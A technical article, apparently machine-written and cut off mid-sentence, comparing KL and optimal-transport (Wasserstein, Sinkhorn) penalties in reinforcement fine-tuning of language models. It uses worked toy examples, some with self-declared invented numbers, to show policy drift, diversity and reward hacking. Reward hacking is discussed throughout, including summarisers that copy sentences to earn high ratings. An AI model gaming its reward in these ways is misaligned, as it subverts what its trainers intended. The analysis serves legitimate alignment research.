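# Optimal-transport penalties in language-model fine-tuning and their effects on policy drift, output diversity and reward hacking

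## Penalties for moving away from the starting model, and how optimal transport measures distance

An optimal-transport penalty is a term in the objective used to fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning. It lowers the model's score according to how far its outputs have moved in meaning from those of the starting model. Most fine-tuning instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for each output separately, without accounting for what the outputs mean. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the least total cost. Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in 1942.

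A language model takes a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a response, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a probability distribution over next tokens, or over whole responses, given a prompt. Reinforcement fine-tuning samples responses from the policy, gives each a numerical score, the reward, and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The reward may come from a program that checks an answer or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

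A reward model is reliable only near the text it learned from. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, asked people to pick the best of four continuations, and trained a reward model on their choices. The first continuations all came from the original model, so a policy that had moved far from it would produce text on which the reward model had no training. Maximising a sentiment score without any restraint, they note, would lead to incoherent continuations. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model, and subtracted a penalty for distance from it. Written generally, the objective is

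E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model. D measures the distance between the distributions π and π_ref, and the penalty coefficient β sets how much that distance counts against the reward. An optimal-transport penalty changes only D in this formula.

The penalty is meant to influence policy drift, output diversity and reward hacking. Policy drift is how far the trained policy has moved from the reference model, under a stated distance. Output diversity is how varied a model's responses to one prompt are, under a stated measure. Reward hacking is scoring higher on the training reward without improving, or while worsening, what the reward was meant to measure. Ziegler and colleagues found a possible case of reward hacking when their summarisation models learned to copy whole sentences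 from the article. People rated the results highly, perhaps because some raters used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

### The KL penalty as a charge on each token

The usual choice of D is the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the reference model,

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y and the logarithm is natural. Nobody can list all responses, but the formula is an average over the policy's own outputs, so sampled responses suffice to estimate it. Ziegler and colleagues simply subtracted β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) from the reward of each sampled response.

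The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this log-ratio is a sum with one term per token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes adding the reward at the last token and subtracting a penalty at every token, including the last. The penalty is β times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. If the policy gives a token probability 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.1, the log-ratio is log 4, or 1.386, and with β = 0.05 the training algorithm subtracts 0.069 at that position. When the policy makes a token less likely than the reference does, the log-ratio is negative, so subtracting the penalty slightly increases the reward. The average log-ratio over the policy's output distribution is never negative.

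The same paper usually used β = 0.05, but used 0.0325 with its largest reward models, reasoning that a better reward model is harder to exploit. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward, which Ziegler and colleagues fixed by normalising the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's samples. Even then, runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. In some experiments they used a controller that changed β by at most 2% per step, raising it when the measured KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below.

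They gave several reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for spreading probability over many outputs. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. On their style tasks, it also had to keep the outputs coherent and relevant, qualities the human raters did not judge. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most implementations still used a KL penalty of this kind as of 2026. He writes that over-optimised models produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters, and reasoning that reads well but ends in a very wrong answer.

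### PPO and GRPO

Most work in this literature uses one of two optimisation algorithms. One is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* for simulated robots and Atari games. In its language-model form, the current policy first produces a batch of responses. PPO then compares the rewards with the predictions of a value function, a network that estimates the reward still to come from each point in the text. This comparison gives each token an advantage, which is positive if what followed was better than predicted. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch, and each step weights a token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its probability at sampling time. Clipping removes any further gain from moving that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2, but changes that make the objective worse still count in full.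 On seven simulated robotics tasks, with a random policy at 0 and the best result at 1, clipping averaged 0.82, the best KL-penalised variant 0.74, and a version with neither −0.39. The band limits each update relative to the previous policy, but many updates together can still move the policy far from the reference model, so fine-tuning needs a separate penalty on that distance.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value function, typically a network about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer's tokens get +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but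 moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. It estimates the penalty at each token as q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. This estimate is never negative, and it averages to the KL divergence because q averages 1 over the policy's own samples. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question with β = 0.04 and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

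GRPO is used both with and without the KL penalty. In recent work that scores mathematical answers with an automatic checker, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes an objective that includes it.

### The family that KL belongs to

KL is one of the f-divergences. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the ratio t = π(y) / π_ref(y) for every outcome y, then averages the results weighted by the reference probabilities. The function t log t gives the reverse KL, and −log t gives the forward KL, which is an average over the reference model's outputs. Half of |t − 1| gives total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, and (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

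Different f-divergences penalize different changes to the policy. Reverse KL grows large when the policy puts probability on outputs that are unlikely under the reference model, whereas forward KL grows large when the policy puts too little probability on outputs that are likely under the reference model. This asymmetry is one reason KL is not a true distance, and it is also relevant to the loss of diversity in KL training. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) shows that any f-divergence can serve as a per-token penalty, as KL does, with a penalty of f(t) / t on the sampled token.

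Every f-divergence compares each token's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference, and uses no other information about the token. Renaming the tokens in the same way in both models therefore leaves every f-divergence unchanged, so f-divergences cannot reflect that "kitten" is a smaller departure from "cat" than "table" is.

### Couplings and ground costs

Optimal transport adds that information through a ground cost, which is the cost of moving one unit of probability from one outcome to another. Consider a vocabulary of four words, cat, kitten, dog and table, taken from an example by Na and colleagues. The probabilities and costs here are invented. Suppose the reference model gives cat 0.60, kitten 0.10, dog 0.25 and table 0.05, and that the ground cost is as follows.

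| | cat | kitten | dog | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| kitten | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| dog | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| table | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Peyré and Cuturi's *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains the problem with warehouses and factories. Each warehouse holds a known stock, each factory needs a known amount, and a shipping company charges a fixed rate per unit for each route. A plan states how much goes from each warehouse to each factory. For two probability distributions, such a plan is called a coupling. It is a table of non-negative numbers P(i, j) whose row sums equal the policy's probabilities and whose column sums equal the reference model's. Its cost is the sum of P(i, j) · C(i, j) over all pairs, where C is the ground cost. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of any coupling.

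If training moves 0.3 of probability from cat to kitten, the new policy is cat 0.30, kitten 0.40, dog 0.25 and table 0.05. Many couplings connect it with the reference. One fills kitten mostly from dog and refills dog from cat, at a cost of 0.31. The lowest-cost coupling moves only 0.3, directly from cat to kitten, at a cost of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the 0.3 goes to table instead, the lowest cost is 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30. The last two columns of the next table repeat both moves with a different reference model, in which kitten has probability 0.05 and table has 0.10.

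| Measure | cat to kitten | cat to table | cat to kitten, reference exchanged | cat to table, reference exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Reverse KL | 0.347 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.347 |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the original reference, KL ranks the two moves in the same order as transport does, but only because the reference gave kitten twice the probability of table. When those two probabilities are swapped, as in the exchanged columns, KL's ranking reverses. This shows that KL doesn't measure similarity in meaning. In practice, it will still frequently agree with a semantic distance, because a good reference model often gives sensible alternatives more probability than absurd ones in that context.

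Total variation is both an f-divergence and an optimal-transport distance. It equals the Wasserstein distance when any two different words are a distance of 1 apart, so it treats all words as equally unlike one another.

The same penalty coefficient β does not restrain the policy equally under both penalties, because KL is measured in units of log-probability and the Wasserstein distance in units of the ground cost. To match the KL penalty for the move to kitten, a transport penalty needs a coefficient 5.8 times as large, while for the move to table the factor is 1.6, so no single conversion makes the two penalties equal. A fair experiment has to tune each coefficient separately or compare policies that have drifted equally far under one stated distance.

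The two measures also differ when the reference gives a token almost no probability. If the reference had given table a probability of one in a million and dog the difference, moving 0.3 to table would produce a KL of about 3.6, but the transport cost would still be 0.30. The Wasserstein distance can never exceed the largest entry in the cost table, whereas KL has no upper limit and becomes infinite if the policy uses a token to which the reference gives probability zero. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, count this as an advantage of transport, because the distance stays finite and informative when two distributions barely overlap. But it also makes a transport penalty weaker at keeping a policy away from text the reference would almost never write.

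An optimal-transport distance reflects differences in meaning only through the ground cost, which someone has to choose. The cost is often the distance between two tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent them. If "legal" and "illegal" were close together under the chosen cost, swapping one for the other would add little to the penalty, however much it changed the meaning of a sentence. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the cost as a modelling decision on which the method's usefulness depends.

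When C is a distance between outcomes, the transport cost is a distance between distributions. This requires C to be symmetric, to be zero only between an outcome and itself, and never to be larger than the total cost of going through a third outcome. The more general p-Wasserstein distance uses the p-th power of the ground distance as the cost and takes the p-th root of the result. With a cost that breaks the conditions, the minimisation still works, but Zhu and colleagues would avoid the word Wasserstein.

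The KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between their next-token distributions at each position. Wasserstein distance does not generally decompose this way, so a penalty that adds up Wasserstein distances between next-token distributions measures something different from the Wasserstein distance between whole responses. The token-level penalty also needs a ground cost between tokens, while the response-level distance needs one between texts.

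### Prices instead of plans

The transport problem has a second form, the dual problem, which yields a number for each token and so fits the per-token charges of reinforcement fine-tuning. Peyré and Cuturi explain it by continuing the story. The operator of the warehouses, unwilling to work out a plan, hands the job to a vendor. The vendor sets a price for collecting a unit at each warehouse, whatever its destination, and a price for delivering a unit to each factory, whatever its origin. The operator will accept only if, on every route, collection plus delivery costs no more than the haulier's rate. Within that limit the vendor charges as much as possible. In symbols, the vendor maximises

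Σ φ(i) · π(i) + Σ ψ(j) · π_ref(j), subject to φ(i) + ψ(j) ≤ C(i, j) for every pair,

where φ and ψ are the dual variables, the two sets of prices. The largest bill the vendor can obtain equals the cost of the cheapest plan.

When probability moves from cat to kitten, one optimal set of dual potentials has φ = 0 for cat and φ = 0.2 for kitten, with ψ = −φ for each word. The transport cost is the sum of φ times the change in probability, which is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, as before. When the probability moves to table instead, φ is 1.0 higher for table than for cat, and the transport cost is 0.30. The difference in φ between two tokens is the rate at which the transport cost changes when the policy shifts a little more probability from one to the other. The potential φ can therefore replace the log-ratio as the penalty on a sampled token, as it does in Wasserstein Policy Regularization, the method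 of Na and colleagues.

The potentials φ and ψ are not unique. Adding a constant to every φ and subtracting it from every ψ leaves the total transport distance unchanged. This is harmless in training because the same constant applies to every token the policy might choose. A less convenient ambiguity is that, in the cat-to-kitten case, the potential for dog can lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.6 without affecting the total. The upper value is the rate at which the total increases when more probability moves from cat to dog. The lower value applies when dog loses probability to cat. Some of the reference's dog probability must then move to kitten, a distance of 0.6, while less of its cat probability has to move there, a distance of 0.2. An exact solver may return any value in the range.

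### Entropic transport and the Sinkhorn iterations

Exact transport is also slow to compute. General-purpose solvers take time that grows at least as fast as d³ log d, where d is the number of outcomes. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a full cost table has about 2.5 billion entries, and a token-level penalty requires solving a new transport problem at every position of every sampled response.

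Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, brought a remedy into machine learning. It adds an entropy term to the problem and minimises

Σ P(i, j) · C(i, j) − (1/λ) · H(P),

where H(P), the entropy of the coupling, is larger the more evenly the plan spreads its probability over pairs. As λ grows, the solution approaches the cheapest exact plan. As λ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the plan that pairs tokens from the two distributions at random. In between there is exactly one best plan, which varies smoothly with the two distributions, and its prices are unique apart from the harmless constant. The plan always has the form P(i, j) = u(i) · K(i, j) · v(j), with K(i, j) = exp(−λ · C(i, j)), so the whole problem comes down to finding two lists of positive numbers, u and v. The Sinkhorn iterations find them by alternating corrections:

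1. Compute K(i, j) for every pair of tokens, and set every u(i) and v(j) to 1.
2. For each token i, set u(i) to π(i) divided by the sum over j of K(i, j) · v(j). The row sums of the plan now equal the policy's probabilities.
3. For each token j, set v(j) to π_ref(j) divided by the sum over i of K(i, j) · u(i). The column sums now equal the reference probabilities, and the row sums are off again, usually by less than before.
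4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until u and v stop changing.
5. Read off the plan from u, K and v, and the price of each token as φ(i) = (1/λ) · log u(i).

On the cat-to-kitten example with λ = 10, the row for cat should sum to 0.30. It sums to 0.517 after one pass through steps 2 and 3, to 0.359 after two and to 0.309 after three. At convergence the price of kitten stands about 0.20 above that of cat, in agreement with the exact dual. (Na and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the logarithm in step 5. The Lagrangian from which they derive the prices gives a plus, and with the minus sign kitten would come out cheaper than cat, although the policy has already given kitten too much.)

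Each pass takes on the order of d² operations, nearly all of them matrix multiplications, which graphics processors handle efficiently. Cuturi reported speeds several orders of magnitude above those of exact solvers. Doing d² operations for a full vocabulary at every token position is still a lot of computation, so practical penalties reduce the size of the problem further.

*Numerical Methods for Large-Scale Optimal Transport* (2022) shows that each half-step of the iteration solves the dual problem exactly for one set of dual variables, which can be read as prices, while holding the other set fixed. It also shows that, in logarithms, each update adds the log of the ratio of the desired total to the current total. Working with logarithms matters when λ is large, because exp(−λ · C) can then be too small for the computer to represent.

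Zhu and colleagues advise setting 1/λ on the same scale as typical ground costs. A much smaller value makes the iterations slow and numerically unstable, and a much larger one blurs the transport plan until it no longer reflects the ground costs. A closer approximation to the exact distance is not always more useful. In Cuturi's tests on images of handwritten digits, the entropic version stayed about 10% above the exact distance even at large λ, but it classified the digits better than the exact distance did.

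### Sinkhorn divergence

Because the entropy term favours plans that spread probability out, the best plan from a distribution to itself moves some probability between neighbours, even though it could leave everything where it is. The entropic cost of comparing a distribution with itself is therefore generally not zero. A more serious problem for a penalty is that the reference model is generally not the policy with the lowest entropic cost.

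With the four words and λ = 10, the policy that minimises the entropic cost gives cat 0.54 and kitten 0.16, compared with 0.60 and 0.10 in the reference. The probabilities of dog and table hardly change. This policy is a blurred copy of the reference, in which each word shares some of its probability with its near neighbours. A penalty of this kind would therefore move a policy away from the reference even with no reward. This effect shrinks quickly as λ grows relative to the costs, and at λ = 100 it is negligible in this example.

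The Sinkhorn divergence removes the offset by subtracting half of each distribution's cost to itself:

S(π, π_ref) = W(π, π_ref) − ½ · W(π, π) − ½ · W(π_ref, π_ref),

with W the entropic transport cost. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and, for suitable ground costs, positive otherwise. It is still not a distance in the strict sense, and it requires additional Sinkhorn runs, since the policy's cost to itself changes throughout training.

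The correction also removes a difference between two versions of the entropic cost. Cuturi subtracts the entropy of the plan, as do Na and colleagues, while Zhu and colleagues add the KL divergence between the plan and random pairing. Both versions have the same best plan, but their values differ, up to a constant, by 1/λ times the sum of the two distributions' entropies. Because the policy's entropy changes during training, subtracting the plan's entropy gives the policy a bonus for spreading out its probability, beyond anything the ground cost implies. This bonus could account for some of the diversity gained under such a penalty. In the Sinkhorn divergence, the extra entropy terms cancel and the two versions agree. Zhu and colleagues observe that many reinforcement-learning methods still use the uncorrected cost, and Wasserstein Policy Regularization is one of them.

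## What the best policy looks like under each penalty

The penalties are easiest to compare in a problem with a single choice. Take one prompt, one token to produce, a known reward r(y) for every token y, and a policy that may be any probability distribution. The best policy maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · D(π, π_ref),

and under KL, exact transport and entropic transport it has a formula short enough to work out by hand.

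This section uses the same four-word vocabulary and ground costs as before, with reference probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.10 for kitten, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for table. In the version by Na and colleagues, the model is given a picture of a small cat and has to say what is in it. Suppose the reward model gives 0 to cat and dog, 0.5 to kitten for being more exact, and 0.9 to table by mistake. The rewards are invented, and the four-word solutions and their short derivations are illustrative calculations, not published experimental results.

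### The KL optimum reweights the reference

Under the KL penalty the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a one-line proof. For any policy π,

E[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The left side is the objective. On the right, log Z does not depend on π, and KL(π, π*) is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty therefore amounts to moving the policy towards a fixed target, π*.

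*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) obtains the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero. At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every outcome, so shifting probability between outcomes can't improve the objective further. With β = 1, this value is 0.129 for all four words. For example, "table" has a reward of 0.9, and its log-ratio is 0.771 because its probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.108.

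The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and finds that fine-tuning researchers largely rediscovered it.

In the example, the KL optimum at β = 1 is cat 0.53, kitten 0.14, dog 0.22 and table 0.11. At β = 0.3 it is cat 0.25, kitten 0.22, dog 0.10 and table 0.42. Every word the reference might produce keeps some probability, because an exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents this property as a guarantee against mode collapse, the concentration of a policy on one or a few outputs. The guarantee is weak in practice, since at β = 0.05 the optimum puts 99.93% on table and about 0.00002% on cat.

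*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that under common settings the optimum itself is a collapsed policy, regardless of the training algorithm. The optimal policy's odds between two outcomes are their odds under the reference model multiplied by exp(reward gap / β), so when β is small, small differences in reward produce very large differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

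When two outcomes have equal rewards, the multiplier is 1 and their odds are the same as under the reference, so cat is 2.4 times as likely as dog at every value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β therefore does not help a rare correct answer catch up with a common one. If the reward is 1 for valid answers and 0 for all others, the optimum for very small β is the reference restricted to valid answers, with their relative odds unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this filtered model as the ideal but argues that a network usually cannot represent it exactly. The paper predicts, qualitatively, that training at small β will instead tend towards policies that the network can represent, which are nearly always valid but concentrate on a few answers. All the formulas here describe the best of all distributions, which a trained network may not reach.

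The policy still collapses when forward KL replaces reverse KL. The optimal policy becomes β · π_ref(y) / (μ − r(y)), where the constant μ makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.3, this policy gives "table" a probability of 0.65, compared with 0.42 under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues likewise warn that forward KL's reputation for covering many modes does not apply when it is used as a penalty.

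### The transport optimum relocates it

The transport penalty contains a minimisation over couplings, which turns out to simplify the problem. Because the policy is free, one can choose the coupling directly and read the policy from its row sums. Only the column sums are fixed, at the reference probabilities. The problem is then to maximise

Σ P(y, y′) · [r(y) − β · C(y, y′)], with column y′ summing to π_ref(y′).

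No constraint links one column to another, so all the reference probability at y′ goes to the y with the largest r(y) − β · C(y, y′). If two destinations tie, any split between them is equally good.

*Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) proves this form for finite sets of actions. *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2022) extends it to continuous ones. Both papers use it to limit single training updates, so the distribution being moved is the previous policy, not a fixed reference model.

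At β = 1, leaving probability at *cat* gives a net reward of 0. Moving it to *kitten* gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and moving it to *table* gives 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so all of *cat*'s 0.60 goes to *kitten*. Moving *dog*'s probability to either *kitten* or *table* would give −0.1, so it stays at *dog*. *Table* keeps its 0.05 because probability that doesn't move incurs no penalty. The table below gives the optimum under each penalty for five values of β, with the words in the order *cat*, *kitten*, *dog*, *table*.

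| β | KL optimum | Transport optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58, 0.11, 0.24, 0.07 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.53, 0.14, 0.22, 0.11 | 0, 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.49, 0.17, 0.20, 0.15 | 0, 0.70, 0, 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.39, 0.20, 0.16, 0.24 | 0, 0.10, 0, 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.25, 0.22, 0.10, 0.42 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

One way to sample from the transport optimum is to draw a word from the reference, then replace it if another word's extra reward exceeds the penalty for the move. When the ground cost is a true distance, each word either keeps all its probability or loses all of it, apart from ties. For example, suppose moving probability from "cat" to "kitten" gains more reward than it adds in penalty. Moving probability from any other word to "kitten" is then also better than moving it to "cat", because the direct distance to "kitten" is never longer than the distance through "cat", so "cat" ends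 up with zero probability.

Cat and dog have the same reward, but cat disappears as soon as β drops below 2.5, because a better word lies close by, while dog survives until β reaches 0.9. Close variants merge into the best of their group, and groups far from any better outcome survive. The policy therefore produces fewer near-synonyms but possibly more distinct kinds of answer.

The ranking of good answers can also change. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to kitten and dog and 0 to the other words. With a very small β, the KL optimum gives kitten 0.29 and dog 0.71, in proportion to their reference probabilities. For any β between 1 and 5, the transport optimum gives kitten 0.70 and dog 0.25, because all of cat's probability moves to its neighbour kitten, and table keeps 0.05. If β falls below 1, table's probability moves too, but kitten and dog both keep some probability however small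 β becomes. The policy can collapse completely onto one word only if that word has a strictly higher reward than all the others.

Total variation, which assigns a ground cost of 1 to every exchange, helps separate the effect of the ground cost from the effect of using transport at all. With the original rewards and β = 0.7, the best policy under total variation moves the probability of both cat and dog to table, which ends with 0.90. Under the semantic cost, table gets only 0.30, because cat's probability can move to kitten at a lower ground cost. The sudden, all-or-nothing moves come from the transport form of the penalty, while the ground cost protects against the erroneous reward.

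When a penalty applies at every token of a response, the same rule holds at each position, except that the best penalised score still attainable after a token replaces that token's reward. These scores are computed backwards from the last token. Under KL, the token-level optima multiply to give the reference distribution over whole responses, reweighted by exp(reward / β). Under transport, they give a sequence of local token replacements, each penalised by the transport cost between the two tokens.

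### Thresholds and reward errors

Under the transport penalty, probability moves from y′ to y only if the gain in reward exceeds β times the ground cost. Nothing moves when β is above the largest ratio of reward gain to cost over all pairs, and Song and colleagues derive this ratio as an upper limit on the useful coefficient. In the example, the limit is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, set by the move from cat to kitten. Under the KL penalty, any difference in reward moves some probability at any β, so the probability of table rises from 0.05 to 0.07 even at β = 3.

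A threshold can filter out small errors in the reward. Song and colleagues suggest that this is why their transport updates handled inaccurate estimates of which action was best better than KL updates did on a toy task with few samples.

A threshold also makes the policy change abruptly. As β falls from just above 0.5 to just below it, table's share jumps from 0.30 to 0.90, and the share is 1 once β is below 0.4. A larger error has the same effect as a smaller β. If the mistaken reward for table grows from 0.9 to 1.6 while β stays at 1, table's share rises from 0.05 to 1 under transport, but only from 0.11 to 0.20 under KL. The transport penalty blocks a distant error completely until the error is large enough to outweigh it, and then gives no protection. Under KL, every error has a partial effect on the policy, which grows smoothly with the size of the error.

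The same β can give the two penalties different strengths, so comparing policies across a row of the table is unfair. One fairer approach is to match the policies on training reward. The transport optimum at β = 1 earns 0.395, including the mistaken reward for "table", and the KL optimum earns the same at β ≈ 0.37.

| | KL, β ≈ 0.37 | Transport, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.395 | 0.395 |
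| Reward if table is really worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Probability of table | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Reverse KL from the reference | 0.48 | 1.36 |
| Transport distance from the reference | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The transport policy earns more than three times as much real reward, since almost all its gain comes from kitten and not from the error. The last two rows show that it has drifted almost three times as far by KL, because it puts 0.70 on a word that the reference gave 0.10, but less than half as far by transport distance. Reporting only KL would therefore make a transport-trained policy of this kind seem to have drifted too far, while reporting only transport distance would favour it, because its training penalised that distance.

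The example favors the transport penalty because the mistaken reward is on a word far from all the others. Suppose instead that the picture shows an adult cat, so the reward for kitten is the error. The transport optimum then moves all of cat's 0.60 to kitten at any β between 0.5 and 2.5. Preventing this takes a β above 2.5, which also blocks every other move in the example. By contrast, the KL optimum at β = 2 gives kitten only 0.12. The transport penalty protects least against reward errors on outcomes that are close, under the ground cost, to those the reference policy already produces. Reward models may well make such errors often, for example by preferring slightly more confident or more flattering wording, but how often they do so is an empirical question.

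### Entropic transport softens the rule and blurs the reference

Practical methods use entropic transport, which adds an entropy term of strength 1/λ. The same derivation works, since the columns still separate. Within each column the best choice is now a soft maximum. Probability from y′ spreads over all words y in proportion to

exp(λ · (r(y) / β − C(y, y′))).

Song and colleagues also derive this form and prove that it approaches the hard rule as λ grows. (They call the entropic cost the Sinkhorn divergence, although it lacks the correction that name usually implies.) The sharpness of each choice depends on λ / β, so lowering β sharpens each choice, as well as making long moves worthwhile.

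With λ = 10 and β = 1, the optimum is cat 0.03, kitten 0.71, dog 0.14 and table 0.11. Dog kept all of its 0.25 under the hard rule, but now 42% of that moves to kitten and table, which both fall short of the threshold by only 0.1. Table's share is the same as under KL at β = 1, so most of the threshold's protection is lost. At λ = 100 the movement from dog is negligible, and the solution matches the hard rule to two decimals.

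If every reward is zero, the formula becomes exp(−λ · C(y, y′)), which doesn't depend on β, and the optimum is the blurred reference described earlier. A larger β always brings the policy closer to the reference under KL or exact transport, but under uncorrected entropic transport it brings the policy closer to the blurred reference, and no value of β removes the blur.

The size of the blur also depends on vocabulary size. Suppose that, in a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, each of the other 50,256 tokens lay at a transport cost of 0.1 from a given token. With λ = 100, each would receive only 0.0045% as much probability as the token keeps, but together they would take about 70% of the token's original probability. At a cost of 0.2, they would take about 0.01% in total. A value of λ that is safe for four words may therefore be unsafe for a full vocabulary, depending on how many tokens lie close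 together.

At the other extreme, if λ is small and β is much smaller, the transport costs have little effect and the optimum is proportional to exp(λ · r(y) / β). This is also the optimum under a KL penalty with a uniform reference and coefficient β / λ. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that KL with a uniform reference amounts to the entropy bonus in Soft Actor–Critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. The penalty would then reward spreading probability across outputs but would not keep the policy near its starting model.

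The bias can blur or sharpen the optimum, depending on how the entropy term is written. Janati, Cuturi and Gramfort (2020), in *Debiased Sinkhorn barycenters*, derive both cases for bell-shaped distributions on a line, with the squared distance as cost. If the penalty subtracts the entropy of the plan, as in the formula above, the optimum for a reference with variance σ² has variance σ² + 1/(2λ). If the penalty instead adds the KL divergence between the plan and random pairing, the optimum has variance σ² − 1/(2λ), and it shrinks to a single point once 1/(2λ) reaches σ². Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018) describe the same shrinking in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*.

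The four-word example gives the following optima at λ = 10 with no reward at all.

| Penalty | cat | kitten | dog | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic cost, subtracting the plan's entropy | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Entropic cost, adding KL from random pairing | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The first convention, which Na and colleagues use, raises the probability of the less common of two close variants by more than half, and the other nearly eliminates that variant.

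The Sinkhorn divergence removes the bias in both cases. Feydy and colleagues prove that the target distribution is its only minimiser for ground costs such as the Euclidean distance and its square, and they find that it takes about as much computation as the uncorrected cost. When rewards differ, the column-by-column solution no longer applies, because the correction includes the transport cost from the policy to itself, which makes the columns depend on each other.

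### Outcomes the reference never produces

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each outcome's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so an outcome with zero reference probability stays at zero however high its reward. A transport penalty stays finite for such an outcome, so the best policy can give it probability if its reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty for moving probability there from an outcome the reference produces.

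Na and colleagues use this contrast to motivate their method, with an example in which KL gives "kitten" and "table" the same infinite penalty. But a language model computes its probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, so exact zeros arise only if someone cuts off the unlikely tokens. For an ordinary model, the practical question is how the penalties treat extremely rare outcomes.

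Suppose the reference gives table a probability of one in a million and gives dog the difference. The transport optimum still puts 0.30 on table at β = 0.7 and all the probability there at β = 0.3, because the rule for where probability goes doesn't depend on how likely the destination was. Under KL, table's share is about 14 in a million at β = 0.3 and reaches one half only when β falls to about 0.035.

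This difference helps if the rare outcome is a good answer that the starting model almost never produces. If the outcome is nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly, only a large ground cost keeps the transport optimum away from it. Neither formula accounts for how training discovers an outcome. The algorithms learn from sampled responses, so if a policy produces a token once in a million draws, training may never sample that token or learn its reward.

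## A transport penalty on next-token probabilities

Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), which Na and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, applies an entropic transport cost at every token of a response. In their main experiments, they fine-tune Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter open model from Google, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful and harmless assistant. The reference model is Gemma-2B after supervised fine-tuning. The ground cost between two tokens is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings in the reference model. These embeddings stay frozen, so the same cost table can be used throughout training.

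### The objective and its dual

At position n of a response, the policy and the reference model both receive the prompt x and the tokens so far, y_<n, and each gives a distribution over the next token. WPR maximises

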